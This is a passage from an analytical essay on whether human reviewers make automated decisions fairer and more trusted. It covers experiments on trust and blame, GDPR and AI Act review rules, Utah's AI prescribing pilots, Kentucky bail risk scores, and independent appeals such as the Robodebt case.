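| Rating | Change in the AI process's rating per point of trust | Further change for the process without AI | 95% interval of the further change |
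|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens had a say | +0.24 | +0.03 | −0.10 to +0.16 |
| The process was fair | +0.18 | +0.09 | −0.01 to +0.19 |
| It will achieve its goals | +0.08 | +0.05 | −0.05 to +0.14 |
| Acceptance of the decision | +0.10 | +0.11 | 0.00 to +0.22 |

People who distrusted politicians rated the AI process lower even though officials had to approve its proposals, which suggests that their distrust spilled over to the AI process. They rated the process without AI lower still, so all four comparisons shifted in the AI's favour as trust fell. None of these shifts was statistically significant. If the shift in fairness ratings is real, moving from complete trust to none would improve the AI process's rating relative to the process without AI by about 0.36 points (4 × 0.09), with an interval from about −0.05 to +0.76.

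Officials approved the sites in both versions and no AI decided alone, so the comparison doesn't test the benefit of adding a reviewer. The versions also differed in more than the use of AI, because the alternative was a citizens' council, an unusually participatory way to plan wind turbines. Lünich and colleagues note that the difference in citizens' say might be smaller if the alternative were ordinary administration.

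Describing an institution's safeguards may also do little to win over people who distrust it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues (2023) in which information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust or support. Their existing trust in government and in AI and their privacy concerns predicted their views better. Kleizen and colleagues suggested that more human involvement and a right of appeal might help. But if people who distrust the government also distrust its officials, offering an official as a reviewer may work no better than the ethical information did.

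Such doubt isn't necessarily a mistake. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, distinguish trust from trustworthiness and point out that groups that have suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that most people accept. A human reviewer is such a signal. It suggests to people whom officials have always treated fairly that somebody will notice an error, but others may take it as a sign that officials will treat them unfairly again.

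#### The kind of review should matter

These reactions probably depend on what the reviewer can do. An officer who uses the camera's photographs to decide whom to fine has nearly as much discretion as an officer making traffic stops, so the distrustful driver gains little from the camera except not being stopped. An officer who can only cancel fines can't leave her worse off than automatic fines would. But he could cancel his friends' fines and uphold hers, which may offend her even though she pays no more.

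An applicant who distrusts recruiters has the least to fear from an appeal, because it happens only if she asks for it. The same is true of an opt-out, which Wang and colleagues included in their hiring experiment and which gives an applicant access to a human from the start. Distrust should therefore make these rights less valuable to her, but it shouldn't make her object to them unless she expects other people to use them to get special treatment.

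An appeal can also go to someone outside the distrusted institution. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) examines submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions. Many favoured existing channels, such as complaints procedures, an ombudsman or an administrative review body. A driver who distrusts the police may be willing to let an ombudsman review her fine. But few submissions considered whether these bodies, which governments designed to correct human errors, could deal with machine errors. For example, an ombudsman who is used to questioning police officers may not know what to ask about a faulty sensor.

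### Who gets the blame

People may also want a human reviewer so that somebody is responsible when a decision goes wrong. Some legal scholars fear that an algorithm undermines this responsibility, because a judge could blame it for a mistake made on its advice but would have no excuse for rejecting good advice. The safest course for the judge would be to agree with it every time.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame this way. In their first study, 2,765 Americans read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian while driving drunk again. The judge had decided either alone or after an algorithm, a probation officer or both had recommended probation or prison.

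Following the algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame. On a scale from 1 to 10, respondents blamed a judge who followed it about 0.8 points more than one who decided alone, and a judge who rejected it about 0.5 points more. These increases didn't differ reliably from each other or from the effects of a probation officer's advice. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but they didn't blame the judge any less as a result.

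These effects were small and did not detectably affect whether respondents would vote for the judge. In a second study, with 1,423 people in March 2022, the differences were in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant. Together, the results suggest that an algorithm's advice neither shields a judge from blame nor adds much to it.

The second study also suggests that some people expect a reviewer to use personal judgement. Respondents who read that the judge had agreed with the algorithm were more likely to think that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. One respondent wrote that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues estimate that this belief accounts for about 66% of the extra blame for agreeing. But the extra blame was very small, so that share amounts to only 1.7% of the blame scale, and they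 warn that the estimate isn't very robust.

This seems to conflict with the finding that people consider light review about as fair as a human deciding alone. The results may differ because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants judged a procedure without knowing how any case had turned out, while Ozer's knew that someone had died. People may accept a reviewer who usually defers to a machine until the machine makes a terrible mistake.

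Ozer and colleagues also measured respondents' trust in experts generally, but not their trust in the courts. When the judge rejected the algorithm's advice to imprison the driver, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about 33% more than those with the least. When the judge followed the algorithm's advice to grant probation, those with the most trust blamed the judge about 17% less than those with the least. Trust in experts made almost no difference to blame when the judge decided alone.

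People who distrust experts apparently saw the algorithm as one more expert, whom a judge could reasonably ignore. If they had seen it as a neutral check on fallible officials, they should have been more critical of a judge who overruled it. So distrust of experts can make people more willing to accept a reviewer's power to overrule the machine, as long as they don't count the reviewer as one of those experts.

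The story covered only one kind of error, a release that ended in a death. Ozer and colleagues couldn't study the opposite error, imprisoning someone who wouldn't have offended, because nobody can know what a prisoner would have done if released. A defendant who distrusts judges has most reason to fear that second error, and she might well blame a judge who overruled an algorithm to lock her up.

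## What does this mean for rules that require human review?

Many laws that allow automated decisions also require a person to supervise them or hear complaints. This requirement helps someone who fears that a machine will make a mistake and trusts an official to catch it. It does less for a driver who wanted a traffic camera because she distrusts police officers, since the official who checks the camera's output may well be a police officer.

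### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An automatic loan refusal is the usual example. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

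The regulation specifies human intervention "on the part of the controller", the organisation that decides how to use the data. A bank's customer can therefore insist on a human reviewer, but that reviewer will work for the bank. A separate EU directive has a similar rule for the police, so if the police fined a driver automatically, her reviewer would come from the police.

EU data protection authorities say that an organisation can't escape Article 22 with a token review, such as an employee clicking "approve" on every decision, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The law may soon change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a European Commission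 package of November 2025 that would amend the GDPR and several other laws to cut businesses' costs. As first proposed, the package would let a company use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and courts. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For facial recognition and similar systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this for the police.

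Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for these uses to 2 December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

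The United States has no general equivalent, but California's privacy regulations cover significant automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or health care. A business must generally let people opt out of such a decision unless it lets them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the result. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already automate these decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

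Under all three rules, the organisation that uses the machine can choose the reviewer from its own staff, though whether that matters depends on what reviewers do.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year test in Utah of an AI that prescribes acne treatments. Patients pay $4.99 for a subscription and upload photographs of their faces, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI then chooses from preapproved topical treatments. Human review shrinks as the pilot grows, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

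| Stage | Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | About 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Reviews a sample of prescriptions each week |

Reports differ on whether the second stage ends with the 500th patient or covers about 500 more.

All three stages include human review, but it protects patients in very different ways. In the first, a physician can stop a bad prescription. In the second, the patient may already have put the cream on her face by the time a physician reviews the prescription. In the third, a physician will never see most patients' prescriptions, and the weekly sample mainly shows how often the AI makes mistakes. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, objected to this kind of design in an earlier Utah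 pilot because it makes human review "episodic rather than continuous".

A hundred patients is also too few to reveal problems that affect a small group. Suppose that 2 of the first 100 patients have dark skin, which would roughly match the Black share of Utah's population, and that the AI chooses badly for one in five such patients. Physicians would then have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of seeing no bad choice for a dark-skinned patient before they stop approving prescriptions in advance. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, but that average would barely change if the AI did badly for 2% of patients. The mistrustful people whom Lee and Rich interviewed asked about this problem.

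Zaid Fadul, one of the physicians who oversee the pilot, is Nolla's chief medical adviser. He may well be a careful reviewer, but he also has an interest in the pilot's success, so a patient who suspects that medicine puts profit first has little reason to be reassured by his approval.

The company sends the state monthly reports. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), it must also share data with outside auditors whom the state has vetted, and its terms of service can't limit its liability for harm the AI causes. The liability condition matters because a doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts hadn't yet worked out whether the company behind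 a prescribing AI would be responsible in the same way.

#### What the first reviewers found

The acne pilot is too new to have results, but an earlier pilot in Utah has some. Doctronic, a company, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, and a physician reviews every case in the pilot's first phase. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months as percentages, which the table converts into cases per 1,000 requests.

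| What happened | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| ... and the first physician wanted more information | 65 |
| ... and neither the first nor a second physician found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| AI declined to renew and passed the case to a physician | 280 |
| ... and the physician thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

Physicians disagreed with the AI in about 15% of cases (65 + 87 = 152 in 1,000), so they weren't approving whatever it proposed. The worrying cases are the 22 renewals that neither physician found appropriate. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the next phase. At the same rates, physicians would see about 2 of those 22, and only after the AI had renewed the prescription.

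Doctronic's own physicians produced these figures, though the state has begun an independent review. The American College of Physicians (ACP) pointed out in a joint letter that agreement between an AI and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the AI is safe. Both could miss the same warning sign, especially if the physician sees only the information the AI collected.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the refill pilot. The state refused, arguing in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician was reviewing every refill. But that phase was meant to test whether physicians could stop doing so, which means the state was citing human review to defend a programme designed to reduce it.

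### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

Kentucky has much longer experience with human review, and many defendants there have reason to fear the reviewers. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score before setting bail. Release without payment became the default for defendants with low or moderate scores, but judges could override it by giving a reason. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar White defendants with the same scores. Judges in counties with larger White populations also followed the default more often. As a result, racial disparities in bail grew after the law took effect.

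Someone who distrusts judges would have predicted this. The judges treated Black and White defendants differently after the score had produced the same recommendation for both. The score itself may have been unfair, since it drew on criminal records that may reflect unequal policing, but the judges' discretion added to any unfairness already in it.

The machine's recommendations still influenced Kentucky's judges. Ozer and colleagues cite another of Albright's findings, that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges expect to be blamed less for a released defendant's crime if the machine recommended leniency. In the experiments by Ozer and colleagues, the public didn't blame judges less for this reason. Judges may be wrong about the public, or they may worry more about prosecutors and newspapers.

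When a machine discriminates, reviewers often repeat its discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The professionals were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one programmed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender but still influenced by their own prejudices. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

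*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that biased advice can mislead even people who otherwise show no bias. In the experiment, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Applicants whom the AI marked down therefore lost out, even though the participants didn't show the prejudice that distrustful applicants fear when they screened résumés without AI.

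Reviewers can do better than this. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores telephone reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and workers decide which reports to investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of these decisions with what the algorithm alone would have done. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and White children would have been 20% with the algorithm alone, and the workers reduced it to 9%. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better, but there is also evidence that the workers caught real errors. For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score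 was wrong, although they couldn't see the correct one.

The workers in Allegheny County had information that the algorithm lacked, such as what the caller had said, and they had used the tool long enough to learn its weaknesses. The people screening résumés had neither advantage. I suspect this explains much of the difference, though the studies also differ in many other ways.

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, is more pessimistic. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. He thinks the policies also do harm, because they make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and to shift responsibility to the employees who operate them. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and then get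 public approval, before it uses an algorithm. Utah's defence of the refill pilot resembles what Green describes, although Utah did collect data on how its reviewers performed.

### Should there be a reviewer at all?

Human review can increase perceived legitimacy without increasing normative legitimacy. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought a reviewer who usually defers to an algorithm was about as fair as a human deciding alone. An agency could win that approval with a reviewer who never corrects anything. Laux and colleagues consider trust justified when it matches how trustworthy something is. By that standard, a trusting resident who is reassured because an officer signs every fine may be making a mistake.

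There are good reasons to want a human reviewer, whatever people think of reviewers. Suppose the driver crossed the red light to let an ambulance pass. The rule the camera applies has no exception for her, so someone has to listen to her account, look at the photograph again and cancel the fine. A more sophisticated camera might recognise the ambulance, but there will always be cases its designers didn't foresee, such as a driver fleeing an attacker.

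A reviewer can also give reasons and answer for the decision, though these benefits are less certain. A judge's stated reasons may not be her real ones, while anyone with the formula can see how a simple risk score based on nine facts was calculated. With a large language model, a reviewer may only be able to guess why the machine reached its result. And a reviewer who is formally responsible but has no time to examine each case can end up taking the blame for other people's choices. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

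The case against relying on the reviewer is that review returns discretion to the people whose bias made the machine attractive. Kentucky's experience shows that bias can return this way, and it can do so even if the reviewer can't make anyone worse off. Suppose a camera catches 1,000 White and 1,000 Black drivers, and an officer can only cancel fines. If he accepts the excuses of 200 White drivers and 100 Black drivers, 800 White drivers and 900 Black drivers still have to pay. Nobody is worse off than under the camera alone, but the system no longer fines both groups equally.

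A defender of human review can reply that replacing an officer with a camera still leaves the police in charge, because they buy the camera and set it up. Albania's prime minister likewise remains responsible for Diella. Doctronic shows how much this control can matter. After reviewers judged some of the AI's refusals too cautious, one of the company's founders said it could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may be medically sensible, but the company makes the decision, and it affects every later patient.

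I think this reply is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection. An institution makes far fewer decisions when it configures a machine than when its staff judge thousands of people, and it can write those decisions down. A council can find out that the cameras issue tickets at 6 miles per hour over the limit and test whether they treat identical cars alike, but it can't inspect an officer's reasons for letting one driver go. But a bad setting affects everyone at once, and nobody outside the police will discover it if the police keep the settings secret.

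So the right safeguard depends on where the unfairness comes from. If it comes from officers' treatment of individual drivers, a reviewer with wide discretion could bring it back, so the rules should limit that discretion, for example by requiring written reasons and a public count of how often reviewers cancel fines for each group. If it comes from the choice to put most of the cameras in one neighbourhood, even a fair officer who reviews fines one at a time can't correct it, because each fine may be valid. Correcting it requires someone with power over the whole system.

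### Other ways to check the machine

One way to limit the institution's control is to choose a reviewer from outside it. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah's new medical pilots include outside evaluators. But outside reviewers also need power, which the medical board lacked in the Doctronic pilot. The board was independent of the company and deeply worried about the pilot, but it could only advise the state and learned of the pilot after it had begun. Its protest may still have had some effect, since the state later set up a joint working group, and KSL reports that board members helped develop the acne pilot. There is no good evidence yet on whether distrustful patients find outside evaluators more reassuring than a company's own physicians.

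Choosing reviewers who reflect the affected group has better support, though the evidence is indirect. Black participants in Gaozhao and Wright's experiment preferred a Black official to an algorithm, and police officers' backgrounds can affect what they do as well as how people see them. *The role of officer race and gender in police-civilian interactions in Chicago* (Ba, Knox and colleagues, 2021) compared officers working in similar conditions and found that Black officers made fewer stops and arrests than White officers and used force less often, especially against Black civilians. However, the officers in that study were not reviewing a machine's decisions. A city can recruit reviewers more widely, but matching each driver with a reviewer of her own race would probably be illegal in the United States.

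Letting people choose between a human and a machine fits the evidence that distrustful people disagree about which they prefer. Those who fear the officer could choose the camera, while those who think the police have rigged it could choose the officer. Most applicants in the Philippines took the AI interview when they had a choice, and California's opt-out gives people a similar choice. The Utah Department of Commerce writes that Doctronic's patients can always ask for a human physician. But a choice helps only if at least one option is decent, and an employer might draw conclusions about applicants from what they pick. Offering a choice may be impossible for traffic fines, because the camera catches drivers before anyone can ask them which they prefer.

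Published audits can reveal patterns that no single case would show, such as an AI that does badly on dark skin, but companies may not publish them. New York City has required employers since 2023 to post bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for these audits on the websites of 391 employers and found 18. Employers without a posted audit weren't necessarily breaking the law, because they have a lot of freedom to decide whether it covers their tools. In the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, the people audits are meant to protect valued an independent audit less than any other safeguard.

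An audit before launch can't permanently establish that a system is trustworthy, either. Laux and colleagues argue that trustworthiness requires continuing checks and communication, and that it makes little sense to label a complex system "trustworthy" before it reaches the market. They were discussing the draft AI Act, which let many developers of high-risk systems choose between checking their own systems and hiring an outside auditor. The draft also gave no defined role to the people the AI would judge, though the final Act gives some of them a right to an explanation.

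The last option is an appeal to an independent body, such as a tribunal or an ombudsman. The driver who makes way for an ambulance still gets the hearing she needs, but the police no longer decide her case. Such appeals can help the people who bring them without stopping a faulty system, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015, the government used an automated calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, many of whom didn't owe it. Some appealed, and from 2017 independent tribunal members found that the method had no legal basis. But the tribunal didn't publish those rulings, the government neither challenged them in court nor applied them to anyone else, and the scheme continued until late 2019 (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023).

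For the distrustful driver, I would combine an independent appeal with regular audits of both the camera and the appeals, and require the city to act when a ruling affects other drivers too. The evidence for this combination is that its parts have failed when used alone, which is weaker evidence than a test of the whole would provide. Such a test would be fairly cheap. A city could ask drivers how far they trust the police, randomly assign them to a police reviewer or an independent one, and compare how many appeal, how many win, and how many think the process was fair.

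### Company staff and officials as overseers of advanced AI

Human oversight of the most advanced AI usually means that a company's staff test a model before its release and monitor it afterwards, while government officials check some of their work. Only a minority of CIP's respondents trusted AI companies, and only a minority in the OECD's 2026 report had high or moderately high trust in their national government. The samples are too different to show which of the two people trust more. Most of the findings about distrust don't apply directly to this kind of oversight, because they concern people whom an official might treat unfairly as individuals. A model's release has no single defendant or job applicant who could choose between a human and a machine or appeal the result. But the problem of reviewers who work for the organisation under review does seem to apply. A safety tester whose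 employer wants to release a model is in much the same position as Nolla's chief medical adviser, and people who distrust the company have as much reason to want someone else to check. The studies of judges, police officers and doctors can't show whether those people would accept government officials, or a second AI, in that role.
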